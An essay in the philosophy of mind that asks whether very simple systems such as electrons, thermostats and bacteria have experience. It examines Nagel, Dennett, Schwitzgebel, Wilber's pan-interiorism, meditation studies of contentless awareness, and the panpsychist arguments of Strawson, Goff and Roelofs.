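# Attributing Experience to Very Simple Systems

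## What does it mean to say that a simple system has an inside?

Philosophers of mind and scientists who study consciousness ask whether very simple systems have experiences. Most people believe that other people, dogs and horses have feelings, but opinions differ about fish and insects. Some philosophers and scientists have argued that even simpler things, which have no brain and in some cases aren't alive, also have or might have a subjective side. This supposed inner side is sometimes called "interiority", and it could be far slighter than anything in human life.

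Five examples cover the range of very simple systems. An electron is about as simple as a thing can be, but some panpsychists, who hold that some form of experience is a basic and widespread feature of matter, think it has experience. A thermostat closes a switch when the room gets cold and opens it when the room warms up. A bacterium swims towards food and keeps itself alive. A network of a few logic gates (devices that turn input ones and zeros into a single one or zero) can meet the conditions that certain scientific theories set for consciousness. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes a small learning program that moves about a very simplified virtual world and has to satisfy three competing needs to stay "alive".

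An engineer can draw a thermostat's whole mechanism on one sheet of paper. Two people who understand the drawing can agree on how the thermostat works and still disagree about whether it feels anything.

### Experience and its neighbours

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), which counts an organism as conscious exactly when there is "something that it is like to be that organism", and specifies that it must be like something *for* the organism. This is what experience, or phenomenal consciousness, means. Nagel was writing about organisms, so applying his phrase to a thermostat stretches it a little, but the meaning is the same. Either there is something it is like, for the thermostat, to be a thermostat, or there is nothing.

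To ask what it is like to be a bacterium is to ask how things are for the bacterium, if they are any way at all. Nagel warned that the word "like" misleads people into looking for a resemblance, such as the human sensation that comes closest to swimming up a sugar gradient.

Having an inside in this sense is different from having a spatial interior or processing information. A thermostat has a casing and a bacterium has a membrane, but a person who opens either finds more parts, each with its own outer surface. To show the limits of information processing, Edelman and Fekete (2013), in *I am what I am*, borrow an example from the neuroscientists Balduzzi and Tononi, the sensor chip in a digital camera. An outside observer can treat the chip's million light-sensitive diodes as one device with 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible states, enough to register an astronomical number of different pictures.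 In itself, though, the chip is a million separate diodes with two states each, and the picture exists for the photographer rather than for the chip. Edelman and Fekete draw from this a constraint they call non-negotiable: experience has to belong to the experiencer intrinsically, and cannot depend on how an outsider reads the system. This is an assumption rather than a result, though it is hard to see how Nagel's "for the organism" could mean much without it.

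Having an experience is also different from being self-aware. Nagel assumed that animals without language or thought have experiences but no beliefs about them. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel likewise distinguishes consciousness in the primary sense from being awake and from knowing about oneself. A toothache does not obviously require the thought "I have a toothache". Some philosophers think every experience involves some slight awareness of itself. They may be right, but they need an argument, because this doesn't follow from the meaning of the word "experience".

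### Wanting and the intentional stance

Goal-directed behaviour causes most of the confusion because ordinary speech doesn't clearly distinguish it from feeling. People say that a thermostat wants the room at twenty degrees, and this is a useful way to describe what it does. Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) explains why such talk works without assuming that the system feels anything.

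Dennett's example is a game against a chess computer. To predict the machine's next move, an opponent could trace the currents through its circuits, which Dennett calls taking the physical stance. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. The opponent could instead read the program and assume that the machine will run as its makers designed it to, which is the design stance. If the program is good enough, this becomes unmanageable too, and the opponent has to take the intentional stance, which means treating the machine as a rational player. The opponent lists the information the machine has, assumes that it aims at checkmate, works out its best move, and expects that one. Dennett adds that this works whatever players think about the machine's consciousness. Whether they call the things they ascribe to it "beliefs" or "belief-analogues" makes no difference to the prediction.

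Ten years later, Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, extended the method to clams, apple trees, thermostats and even lightning. An electrician had told him that lightning wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into second-best paths, and that one protects a pump by giving the lightning a better path. To test whether the method applies to everything, Dennett considers the lectern in front of him. If it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, the stance predicts that it will not move, and it doesn't. But everyone already knew that, so the beliefs and desires add no predictive power. The case for the thermostat is only a little stronger. Dennett is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, but then takes most of their content away, because the same mechanism wired to a different sensor would regulate the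 water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in its states is specifically about heat. He imagines giving it eyes, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do unchanged, and at some point it seems right to say that it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it heats.

Dennett holds that anyone is free to take or refuse the intentional stance, but that whether it succeeds is an objective matter. He is answering the objection that wanting exists only in the observer's interpretation, since an engineer can understand a thermostat without mentioning wants, and Robert Nozick suggested that sufficiently clever Martians could predict us the same way. Dennett replies that Martians who tracked every particle involved in a purchase of shares would still miss that countless other finger movements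 would have placed the same order. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* discusses a further condition, unity. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those episodes, so "it wants food" groups facts that chemistry does not. A simple thermostat does one thing in one way, and a single mechanical explanation covers every instance.

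Even if "the thermostat wants" passed every test that Dennett or his critics could set, the speaker would only have learned something about how to predict a switch. The enriched thermostat goes from regulating a tank to buying fuel, and no step mentions feeling or depends on it. Claims about experience don't depend on the intentional stance either. The stance doesn't help us predict an electron, but that is no objection to panpsychism, which makes no claim about what electrons believe.

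Some researchers think that explaining a function can, in special cases, also explain experience. Solms and colleagues argue that this is true of one function, the regulation of competing needs by feeling, and that a full account of it would automatically explain experience. Nagel had allowed for a connection of this general kind when he said that perhaps nothing could behave in all respects like a person without experiencing anything. But he added that, if this is true, somebody has to show it, because nobody can discover it just by analysing the concept of experience.

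### Why there is no thermometer for experience

Scientists in many fields stop such arguments with an operational definition, which fixes a term by a procedure for finding out whether it applies. Temperature can be defined this way. A cook puts a thermometer in the soup, waits until the reading stops changing, and reads off the number. Two cooks who get different numbers can check both thermometers in melting ice and boiling water to find out which is faulty, without having to agree on what heat is. People measured temperature usefully long before physicists could explain it by the motion of molecules.

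The explanation of temperature also showed where the term stops applying. Edelman and Fekete remark that it makes no sense to ask what the temperature of an atom is. Temperature is a property of large collections of particles, and they suspect that experience is too. If they are right, asking whether an electron has experience would be meaningless, and even "no" would not be a correct answer. Physicists can explain why the question about the atom is meaningless because they know what temperature consists in, but no one yet knows what experience consists in.

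Tests such as verbal report and response to stimulation detect some behaviour, structure or causal role. Nagel complained that the theories of his day were all logically compatible with there being no experience at all, and the same is true of these tests. Verbal report works for adults who can talk, but it can't be used on bats, and Solms and colleagues point out that it does not suit their own program, which they did not build to communicate. If response to stimulation is the test, a snail has experience because it reacts when its eyestalk is touched, but so does a thermostat, and most people will conclude that the test is detecting something other than experience.

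The early makers of thermometers had no theory of temperature, but they could check their instruments against one another and against ice, steam and the human hand. Consciousness researchers can do something similar with people, by comparing a measure of brain activity with what the people say they felt. When they apply the measure to a bacterium, they have nothing to compare it with.

### Definition by example

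None of this makes experience undefinable. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, replies to Keith Frankish, who argues that phenomenal consciousness does not really exist. Schwitzgebel begins by conceding that the respectable kinds of definition work badly here. An analytic definition divides a concept into parts, as when "rectangle" is defined as a flat four-sided figure with right angles. Experience does not seem to have such parts, and any proposed division would beg the question against researchers who reject it. A functional definition names a causal role, such as pumping for the heart, but there is dispute over what role experience plays, if any. Synonyms such as "qualia" face Frankish's original challenge that the term either carries extravagant commitments or means something nobody found puzzling.

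Schwitzgebel explains what "experience" means by giving examples. Someone can learn the word "furniture" from positive examples such as tables, chairs and lamps and negative ones such as doors, sinks and vacuum cleaners, and then sort a dresser correctly. For experience, his positive examples are the look of a page, a headache, an imagined tune, sudden fear on the road, a craving for dessert and a dream. His negative examples are the growth of one's fingernails, the absorption of fats in the gut, the unexercised disposition to answer "twenty-four" to "six times four", and a picture flashed and masked too quickly for anyone to see. Experience is the most obvious feature that the positive examples share and the negative ones lack. The method works only if there is one such obvious feature and the positive examples aren't a hodgepodge, and Schwitzgebel thinks both conditions hold. He deliberately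 leaves doubtful cases such as snails off both lists, because he wants the concept to leave open whether they have experiences.

This seems to me the best definition on offer for human beings, and it gives out well before the electron.

The negative examples separate what belongs to a person's experience from what does not, but none of them is a whole system that all parties agree has no experience. For example, nobody feels their own fingernails growing. A panpsychist can accept this and add that the cells at the root of the nail may have some faint experience that the person does not share. Dreamless sleep comes closest, but the sleeper is still a human being. Adding a stone or a thermostat to the list would not help, because the parties disagree about whether such things have experience.

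Schwitzgebel anticipates part of this problem. He suggests that if some form of panpsychism were true and the negative examples had experience too, the word could still pick out the feature that the positive examples have and that people wrongly assume the others lack. The word would then keep its meaning but lose the contrast that made it possible to sort new cases. He compares learning "experience" to learning "pink" from pens, shirts and cherry blossom. Someone taught this way can tell whether a new scarf is pink, but the examples don't help her decide whether a single molecule of the dye is.

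One way to decide whether a simple system has experiences is to find a deeper feature that the agreed cases share and test the system for it. Schwitzgebel lists ten features that a reasonable theorist might consider essential to consciousness, and several would settle the simple cases. If every experience must be able to interact flexibly with other thoughts and experiences, and can never be just a step in a reflex from stimulus to response, then a thermostat has no experiences. If having an experience entails being in a position to know about it, then an electron has none, and very likely neither does a bacterium. But he argues that we can't determine which of the ten are essential through introspection or conceptual analysis. A feature might be present in every human experience because experience requires it, or only because humans have it.

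### Other minds

Each of us can observe only our own experience and has to infer everyone else's. This is the problem of other minds, which Solms and colleagues raise about their program in the same terms that philosophers use about other people. We usually make the inference by analogy. When I burn my hand, I wince and it hurts. You have a hand and a nervous system like mine, and you also wince when you burn your hand, so presumably it hurts you too.

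The analogy is well supported for a neighbour, who resembles us in body, behaviour, ancestry, upbringing and speech. A bat lacks the speech and most of the behaviour, but it is a mammal, and Nagel assumed that his readers would grant it experience. He chose bats over wasps and flounders because, further down the tree of life, "people gradually shed their faith that there is experience there at all". A bacterium shares distant ancestry and the chemistry of a living cell with us. The learning program has needs of a sort, which its designers gave it. The thermostat responds to cold, as we do, and our only connection to the electron is that we contain electrons.

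Nagel worried mainly about how to conceive of a bat's experience, and less about how to know that it has any. A person can ascribe a particular experience only to a creature similar enough for them to roughly take up its point of view, and this works less well the more the creature differs from them. We can still be confident that a bat has experience without knowing what it is like. With a bacterium, we doubt both whether it has experience and what that experience would be like, and each doubt makes the other worse, because it is hard to look for signs of something without even a rough idea of it.

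A weak analogy with humans does not show that a system has no experience, however. Nagel imagines Martians, built quite unlike us, who cannot form any conception of human experience and conclude that there is nothing precise it is like to be human. We know they are wrong because we are the humans. Someone who concludes that a bacterium has no experience because they find nothing in it to identify with is reasoning as the Martians did. Saying that a bacterium enjoys sugar may correctly predict that it will swim towards sugar, but the successful prediction does not show that it feels anything. To do better, someone would have to say what they are attributing to the bacterium without relying on the human case, and then what observation could show that the attribution is right.

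## What can a property found at every level consist of?

The American writer Ken Wilber, in *Integral Psychology* (2000), holds that an inner side exists at every level of nature, from subatomic particles to people, but takes a different form at each level. This lets him do without the human case, because he can credit a bacterium or an electron with something other than any human kind of experience. He doesn't have to claim, for example, that an electron has moods. But if the electron's inner side has no particular feature in common with a toothache, it is hard to say what the two are both examples of.

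### A ladder of interiors

Wilber starts from the holon, a term Arthur Koestler introduced in 1967 for something that is both a whole and a part of a larger whole. Curvo (2020), in *Panpsychism and the Combination Problem*, gives the example of an atom, which is a whole but also part of a molecule, which is part of a cell. Wilber thinks reality consists of holons and that they nest without limit in both directions, so there is no smallest one. A pile of sand is not a holon, because it is only a heap, but the atoms in it are.

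Wilber holds that every holon has an exterior, which scientists can observe, and an interior, which is the holon from its own side. He pairs kinds of interior with kinds of exterior in a series of levels, and the main ones are as follows.

| Exterior | Interior |
|---|---|
| Atoms | Prehension |
| Cells | Irritability |
| Neurons | Sensation |
| Animals with a reptilian brain stem | Impulse |
| Animals with a limbic system | Emotion |
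| Animals with a complex neocortex | Concepts |

Wilber places perception between sensation and impulse, and images and symbols between emotion and concepts. "Irritability" is an old biological term for a living cell's capacity to react to disturbance. "Prehension" comes from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead and means, roughly, one thing's taking account of another. Wilber includes many levels because he thinks other writers leave gaps. David Ray Griffin, a follower of Whitehead, goes from single neurons to a mind in one step, and Wilber finds a series of small steps easier to believe.

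He calls himself a "pan-interiorist" and not a panpsychist. Panpsychists, as he reads them, pick one kind of interior, such as feeling or soul, and attribute it even to atoms, which he categorically rejects. He thinks there are interiors at every level, but that no single type of interior is found at all of them. He therefore calls consciousness in the broad sense "ultimately unqualifiable", meaning that no quality describes it, and equates it with what Buddhists call emptiness.

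Wilber argues from the meaning of the word "exterior" that atoms have interiors. Atoms have exteriors wherever there is a boundary between one and the next, and he thinks a world with exteriors and no interiors makes as little sense as a world with ups and no downs. Gerry Goddard, an astrologer and writer on spiritual psychology, worked within much of Wilber's framework but disputes this argument. In *Consciousness and the Holonic Infrastructure*, he points out that an atom's exterior is merely its spatial boundary with other atoms, so the corresponding interior is merely spatial too. Wilber's own remarks about rocks support this objection. A rock has a boundary and an inside, but Wilber writes that its inside is "just more exteriors". If a boundary doesn't give a rock the kind of interior he means, it can't give an atom one either. He must be relying on something else about atoms, presumably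 their wholeness, and it isn't obvious why a whole should have a point of view.

Wilber does not insist on his claim about atoms. He tells readers to push interiors down as far or as little as they wish, and is willing to settle for Dennett's suggestion that a sort of sentience begins with amoebas. He would then not have to explain what interior an electron has, but he would still have to say what an amoeba and a person share.

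### From every level to no particular nature

Wilber doesn't set out the reasoning that leads him to "unqualifiable", but it seems to run as follows.

1. Every kind of experience that anyone can name, such as sensation, emotion or conceptual thought, first appears at some level and is absent below it.
2. Interiority is present at every level.
3. Interiority is therefore none of these kinds.
4. Interiority therefore has no specific nature.

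The third step follows from the first two. If an atom has an interior and has no emotions, its interior can't consist of emotion, and the same reasoning applies to everything else on the list. Anyone who rejects the third step has to deny one of the first two. Griffin denies the first because he thinks very simple feeling exists at every level, and Goddard denies the second.

The fourth step does not follow, as a comparison with mass shows. Hardness, elasticity and temperature belong only to large collections of particles, whereas an electron and an anvil both have mass. The reasoning in the first three steps correctly implies that mass is not hardness, elasticity or temperature, but nobody concludes from this that mass has no specific nature.

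Mass comes in amounts. An electron has about 9 × 10<sup>−31</sup> kilograms of it and a large horse about 500. Mass also appears in physical laws. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so the same push accelerates a heavier object less, and a physicist who ignored mass would predict the wrong motions. A farmer can measure the horse's mass with a scale, and a physicist can work out the electron's from the way electric and magnetic fields bend a beam of electrons. The two procedures look nothing alike, but the same laws connect them, so physicists can say that both measure one quantity, which is how a word people learned by lifting stones came to apply to electrons.

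The argument therefore needs a further premise between its third and fourth steps, namely that a property has no specific nature if it is none of the nameable kinds and also lacks amounts, a place in laws and any means of measurement. Even this premise is doubtful, because a property might have a definite nature that nobody has yet specified. A more cautious conclusion would be that nobody has said what interiority is. Wilber seems to hold both positions. "Unqualifiable" implies that there is no quality to know. Elsewhere in the same endnote he writes that we can't say with any assurance what is "in" the interiors of the lower levels, which implies that something is in them but we don't know what.

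Interiority does badly on all three counts. Wilber ranks interiors from lower to higher but gives no unit for measuring how much interiority something has. As for laws, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed in 1995, in a passage that Curvo quotes, treating experience as a fundamental feature of the world alongside mass, charge and space-time. He hoped to build a theory of experience on this basis, and perhaps someone will. But he made the proposal because everything in physical theory is compatible with the absence of consciousness. Unlike mass, experience isn't needed for physics to make successful predictions.

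Some of the lower rungs have names that biologists use for things they can measure, but what they measure is exterior. A biologist can measure irritability by prodding a cell and timing the response. Wilber includes tropism in one list of interiors, and a botanist can measure it by the angle at which a seedling has bent towards a window. A response to stimulation is no better evidence of an inner side in a cell than in a thermostat. If "irritability" instead means something that the cell undergoes as it reacts, we learn from the name only that cells are supposed to have it.

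### Colour and red

Anything coloured has a specific colour. A door, for example, may be red or blue, and a more exact description gives its shade. Philosophers call a general property like colour a determinable and its specific forms determinates. Colour has content and can be described even though coloured doors don't all share a single shade.

Wilber's position would make good sense if interiority were a determinable, as colour is. It would be no more mysterious that some levels lack a particular type of interior than that some doors aren't red. Red and blue have in common only that both are colours, not an ingredient that a person could isolate and look at by itself. Similarly, Wilber can't name an ingredient common to irritability and emotion, but that wouldn't refute him.

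Red and blue, however, belong together in a way that can be checked. A painter can mix a series of purples that leads from one to the other in steps too small to see, and can place each purple by its hue, brightness and saturation. People can compare their own experiences in this way to some extent, and say that one pain is sharper than another or that unease has grown into fear. But nobody has felt a cell's irritability, so nobody can compare it with a pain and find out whether one shades into the other. Wilber has ordered bodies and nervous systems and written the name of an interior beside each, and the order would be the same even if the lowest names referred to nothing.

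A determinable such as colour can also be absent at some levels. Red paint has a colour although a single electron has none, and physicists explain the paint without attributing a faint or primitive colour to the electron. If interiority is like colour, it can have a definite content without a common type, but then we have no reason to expect it at every level.

### Layers of parts

In another passage that Curvo quotes, Wilber says that consciousness is "depth", which is a relationship among holons rather than a quality like sensation. Curvo takes this to mean that each holon contains layers of smaller holons. A cell is deeper than a molecule because it contains molecules, which contain atoms.

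This at least specifies the universal property, but less fully than it seems to. If holons nest downwards without limit, a molecule and a horse both have infinitely many layers beneath them, so counting layers can't show which is deeper. Depth can then be compared only by containment. A cell is deeper than any molecule inside it, but containment doesn't settle whether the cell is deeper than a snowflake elsewhere, because neither contains the other. Starting the count at atoms would be a convention. Curvo himself numbers the levels for convenience and adds that the numbers aren't supposed to mean anything in particular.

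The larger problem is that someone can work out a thing's depth without learning whether it feels. Wilber describes the linguistic sign, a word together with its meaning, as a holon, yet hardly anyone thinks a word has experiences. He could reply that the meaning is the word's interior, but Nagel's phrase was about how things are for an organism, and a word's meaning exists for the people who use it rather than for the word.

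Wilber also describes an interior as an "opening or clearing" in which exteriors arise. This is closer to what people mean by experience, since it suggests that things appear to somebody. Depth in the sense of containment is fairly well defined, but a stack of layers doesn't amount to things appearing to somebody, and it has no evident connection with feeling. Defining depth as an opening makes the connection obvious, but only because it renames the experience that needed explaining.

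### The dispute over prehension

Prehension is also a relation, and Whitehead's followers think it does connect with feeling. In Whitehead's system, the world consists of brief events. Each event prehends the ones just before it, meaning it takes them up as material for itself, and then becomes material for the events that follow. According to an essay on Integral World, a website for debate about Wilber's ideas, Whitehead generally uses "prehension" and "experience" interchangeably for the inner side of things.

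Wilber accepts prehension as perhaps the earliest form of interior. He thinks Griffin uses "feeling" only for the most rudimentary prehension, but he still objects to the word, because "feeling" and even "experience" seem to him too much to attribute to an atom. This disagreement leaves them with different problems. Griffin can say that feeling exists at every level, but he must then defend the claim that electrons feel. Wilber doesn't have to defend that claim, but he has very little to say about what electrons do have.

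He also has trouble with his own first premise. He says that every interior prehends an exterior at some point. If so, prehension is a type of interior that does go all the way down, contrary to his slogan. He might answer that prehension here means only contact or influence. That would be universal and quite specific, but it would not be a reason to attribute an inner life to anything. A foot influences wet sand by leaving a footprint, and this is no reason to think the sand has an inner life.

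Wilber's main complaint against Whitehead is that prehension is "monological". He argues that Whitehead models his smallest events on a lone subject grasping objects, whereas human beings become subjects only within a shared space of language and mutual understanding. Whiteheadians strongly object that their view is entirely relational, and Griffin has told Wilber that he doesn't regard the basic units as monological. They can add that an event takes account of others in only one direction because it can't be affected by what hasn't happened yet, and that a conversation between two people involves an enormous number of such events going both ways. The dispute matters more for people than for electrons. Both sides draw the basic structure of experience from the human case and then ascribe it to atoms. Wilber says explicitly that this inference is justifiable, but thinks Whitehead started from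 the wrong account of human experience. Even if Wilber is right about that, it wouldn't show that atoms resemble us.

Curvo reports a different complaint from David Skrbina, a philosopher and historian of panpsychism. Wilber says that on the common panpsychist view rocks have feelings or even souls, and Skrbina answers that this misdescribes the view. Skrbina has a point. Galen Strawson, one of panpsychism's best-known defenders, says that it certainly doesn't require stones and tables to be subjects of experience, and Wilber's own sentence exempts Whitehead and Griffin. But Skrbina is poorly placed to object because, as Curvo notes, his own definition of panpsychism ascribes a single inner experience to all objects and systems of objects, which would seem to include rocks.

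Skrbina classes Wilber as a panpsychist, and Wilber partly agrees. *Waves, Streams, States And Self*, also from 2000, endorses "a specific type of panpsychism" and describes the interiors of holons as experiential or "proto-experiential". This makes Wilber's refusal of the label "pan-experientialist" hard to interpret. Experience in Nagel's sense is a general term that covers kinds no human has ever had. If there is something it is like to be an atom, then atoms have experience, and Wilber can admit this without giving them any human type of feeling. If there is nothing it is like to be an atom, then its interiority isn't experience, and by calling it "proto-experiential" Wilber expresses the hope that it could somehow give rise to experience.

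### Awareness with nothing in it

Some meditators report being awake and aware without being aware of anything in particular, with no thoughts or perceptions and often no sense of self. If such a state exists, it might be what remains when everything specific to one kind of experience is gone, and unlike "depth", it would be something people have experienced. In *Minimal phenomenal experience* (2020), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed it as a candidate for the simplest form of consciousness. He drew six constraints on the concept from earlier literature and developed it using sixteen case studies.

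Gamma and Metzinger (2021) then collected reports on a larger scale for *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*. Their working hypothesis is that a form of experience exists without any representation of time, location in space, agency, memory of one's own life or first-person point of view. Between January and April 2020 they ran an online survey in five languages. They first asked whether a person had ever had an experience of "pure awareness". Those who said yes chose one episode and answered 92 questions about it by moving sliders from 0 to 100. The questions covered, for example, whether they had thoughts, whether there was a sense of self and how alert they were.

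They received 3,627 responses, of which 1,403 were complete enough to use. The median age was 52, 77 per cent of the respondents meditated regularly, and 63 per cent answered in German. Gamma and Metzinger then applied factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. They settled on twelve groups, or factors, including "Peace, Bliss and Silence", "Luminosity", "Thoughts and Feelings" and "Witness Consciousness". These factors account for 44 per cent of the variation in the answers, and Gamma and Metzinger describe the model's fit as moderate.

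The survey roughly describes how experienced meditators remember these episodes. It can't show that awareness ever occurs without content, and Gamma and Metzinger deliberately left open whether other contents accompany it. Apart from 17 people who skipped the opening question, everyone who answered the questions in full believed they had had the experience. The sample is also far from random, because Metzinger emailed the first invitations to committed practitioners and asked them to pass the link on. Advanced practitioners had helped him draw up the list of characteristics, and most of them came from the Vipassana and Zen traditions, which were also the most common among the respondents. The respondents were relying on memory, sometimes perhaps years later, to describe a state that is supposed to lack any sense of time.

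Other research casts doubt on the idea that the state is empty. *Evidence synthesis indicates contentless experiences in meditation* compares accounts from several traditions and finds wakefulness, calm, joy and a sense of freedom in experiences that academic writers had called contentless. It concludes that many and perhaps most of these experiences are not truly contentless, and that they are not all the same state. Metzinger maintained in 2024 that pure awareness in meditation is "the best and most natural candidate" for minimal experience. *Spirituality and Consciousness*, an article on his work, calls this an extremely strong thesis and says it significantly influenced the research, including the questionnaire.

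Even if some meditators do reach awareness with nothing in it, that isn't evidence that very simple systems can have experiences. The meditators reach it with a waking human brain, and usually after a good deal of practice. Woods, Windt and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Experiences of Committed Meditators Across Practices Aiming for Contentless States*, recruited 252 people from three traditions that aim at such states, and half of them had practised for more than about 670 hours. An experience with very little in it may still need a very complicated system, just as a cinema needs a projector and a lamp to show a plain white screen. Gamma and Metzinger limit their question to human beings with typical nervous systems.

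Wilber places the meditator's formless consciousness among the higher stages of human development, rather than treating it as a return to the condition of atoms. He says that the true relation of subject to object becomes clear only in spiritual awakening. Someone who had such an awakening might well learn something about human consciousness, but it is much less clear how they could learn anything about the electron unless they already assumed that what they found in themselves is present everywhere.

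### Beginning with life

Goddard thinks the mistake lies in the second premise, the claim that interiority is present at every level. He once accepted it provisionally but later wrote to refute it. He says materialists hold two dogmas. The first is that the world described by physics contains no trace of mind. The second is that whatever comes later must be fully explained by what was there at the start. People who put interiors in atoms reject the first dogma but keep the second. They reason that if a mindless start can't explain minds, and the start must explain everything, then it must have contained a little mind.

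Goddard gives up the second dogma instead. Minds need physical matter as a house needs a basement, but a person can't work out from the basement alone what the upper floors are like. On his account, subjects and objects appear together, with the first living things. A rock is an object only in relation to some creature that perceives it, so it doesn't need an inner side of its own. He suspects that Wilber extends interiors down to atoms partly because the diagram that organises Wilber's system would look lopsided if only its outer half reached the bottom.

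This is a fair account of why people feel pushed to attribute interiors to atoms, but Goddard's alternative has problems of its own. He still has to explain where what the lowest level lacks comes from, and he looks for it in a cosmic source that holds the plans for every level. To make this plausible, he compares the early universe to a larva, which reveals nothing about the adult insect unless someone can read its DNA. But the larva's cells contain that DNA from the start, so the comparison fits the view he is attacking better than his own.

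Goddard's lower limit doesn't depend on the cosmic source, and it has the clear advantage of restoring a contrast. If atoms and rocks have no interiors and the first cells do, a biologist can study how cells differ from rocks. Goddard would still need to explain why interiors begin with the first cells, rather than earlier, with molecules that copy themselves, or much later, with animals that have nerves.

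## Does panpsychism say what simple experience is, and which things have it?

Panpsychists avoid Goddard's problem of saying where interiors begin, because they think experience was present in the smallest parts of matter long before cells existed. They are also more willing than Wilber to say what these interiors are. Most mean experience in Nagel's sense, that there is something it is like to be an electron, or at least some kind of fundamental particle. Neither of the two main arguments for this view depends on electrons behaving as though they felt anything.

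### No experience from what has none

Nagel gave one of the arguments in a 1979 essay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* presents it roughly as follows.

1. A creature with a mind consists entirely of matter, and any matter would do. The atoms in a potato could just as well have been part of a person.
2. The creature's mental properties are not just complicated physical properties.
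3. Complex systems have no truly emergent properties. Apart from a system's relations to other things, everything about it derives from the properties of its parts and their effects on one another.
4. The parts must therefore have some mental or mind-making properties of their own, and since any matter would do, matter in general has them.

The third premise is the weak one. In the 1920s C. Lloyd Morgan and C. D. Broad developed the view that certain arrangements of matter have minds as a basic fact of nature, with no further explanation. Many people dislike this view, but Nagel does not show that it is impossible.

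In 2006, Galen Strawson argued that experience must be present in matter at the most basic level, an argument Coleman restates in *Mind under matter*. Strawson grants that wholes often have properties that their parts lack. No single water molecule is liquid, for example, but the liquidity of water is no surprise once we see how loosely bonded molecules slide over and around one another. By contrast, he thinks nobody could make sense of heavy objects made of points with no mass, or of extended objects made of points with no size. He thinks it would be just as unintelligible for experience to arise from matter without experience.

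The example of mass is weaker than it looks. Only about one per cent of a proton's mass comes from the masses of its quarks. Nearly all the rest comes from the energy of the quarks and of the gluons that bind them, and gluons have no mass. Strawson could reply that this is intelligible, because the energy was there all along and Einstein's equation connects it with mass. That is fair, but the connection became obvious only after people had the equation. Someone in 1850 might have been sure that mass can't come from anything massless. Our present inability to see how experience could come from something else is some evidence that it doesn't, but not proof.

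Even if the argument works, it implies very little about an electron. Strawson needs experience somewhere at the lowest level, and Lewtas (2016), in *Building minds*, points out that quarks might have it while electrons don't. Coleman tries to extend it to everything with an assumption he calls "refundability". He argues that we remain conscious while constantly exchanging matter with our surroundings, so any of the basic building blocks will serve, and all of them must be conscious. But every atom that a person takes in contains both quarks and electrons, so exchanging atoms can't show which of the two matters. If electrons do have experience, we have still learned only that it is the sort of thing from which a human mind could somehow result.

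### What matter does and what it is

The other argument starts from physics. Physicists describe an electron by its behaviour, such as resisting acceleration, attracting positive charges and repelling other electrons. Bertrand Russell observed in the 1920s that such descriptions leave open what the electron is in itself. Russellian monism, named after him, is the view that matter has an inner nature which underlies both its physical behaviour and our experiences.

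In *Do Electrons Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Philip Goff argues for panpsychism. He holds that physicists find out what matter does, but that matter must also have an intrinsic nature, which is what it is apart from its effects. If the mind isn't separate from the body, then a headache is part of the brain's intrinsic nature, and we know about it by introspection. We know nothing else about the intrinsic nature of matter, so the simplest guess is that the rest of matter is experiential too. Goff thinks we would need a reason to suppose that there are two kinds of intrinsic nature rather than one.

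Causal structuralists deny that matter has an intrinsic nature. They think that someone who knew everything an electron does would know everything it is. Goff replies with an example of three matchboxes. The first contains a splurge, which makes blurges. The second contains a blurge, which makes kurges, and the third contains a kurge, which makes splurges. Someone told this has learned a pattern but doesn't know what is in any of the boxes, or even what the contents really do. Structuralists answer that the three have to be defined together, and that Goff begs the question by asking about each one separately.

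The mathematician Max Newman's 1928 argument against Russell, which Bruentrup describes in *Emergent Panpsychism*, helps Goff here. In mathematics, a relation among four objects is any set of ordered pairs of them. Four objects yield 16 ordered pairs (counting each object paired with itself) and so 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, relations. Whatever the objects are, these relations include every possible pattern of arrows among four points. Someone who knows only that four things stand in a certain pattern therefore knows only that there are four of them. Structuralists can reply that physicists mean real causal relations, not arbitrary sets of pairs, but then they must explain what makes a relation causal, and the explanation can't consist only of more pattern.

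So there is a decent case that matter has some nature beyond its structure, but it is much less clear that this nature is experience. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, one can accept that we don't know what it is. Goff's appeal to simplicity also depends on what our experience is a sample of. My headache belongs to me, or to a large part of my brain. If I could tell by introspection that the particles in my brain had experiences, it would be reasonable to expect the same of similar particles in a teapot. But I can't, and it is disputed whether a headache is made of the experiences of particles.

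In the Russellian argument, an electron's experience has a definite role: it is whatever has the mass, charge and spin. But we can't work out from the role what fills it. Bruentrup compares physics to chess, where the rules define a rook entirely by how it moves. A real game needs some object to make the moves, such as a piece of carved ivory or a bottle top, and a player can't work out which from the rules. Similarly, Bruentrup imagines a world in which something other than experience underlies the physical relations, and whose causal network would be indistinguishable from ours.

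### An experience with very little in it

Luke Roelofs, in *Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe*, comes closer to describing an electron's experience. Asked whether an electron has perceptions, memories, imagination or emotional feelings, or can focus its attention, Roelofs says that panpsychists all answer no. They claim only that there is something it is like to be an electron. Planning, self-monitoring and reporting one's states are complicated achievements, which scientists can hope to explain in the usual way. On this view, the experience that remains without them is simple, inert and undifferentiated. Roelofs thinks it is very hard to imagine because anything we imagine becomes mixed up with our own attention and reflection.

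This answers the complaint that panpsychists think electrons have moods. It also goes further than Wilber's pan-interiorism, because Roelofs can say what an electron's experience has in common with a toothache. In both cases, there is something it is like for the subject. This property is general, as colour is, but it has content.

Nobody can say which experience an electron has, though, whereas anyone can look at a coloured door and see which colour it is. Roelofs describes the electron's experience mostly by listing what it lacks. We might learn more from the word "simple" if we had a scale of simpler and simpler experiences to extend downwards. But we would have to build that scale from human cases, and even the meditators' simplest experiences depend on a waking human brain. Panpsychists have given a meaning to the claim that electrons have experience, but they haven't told us what that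 experience is like.

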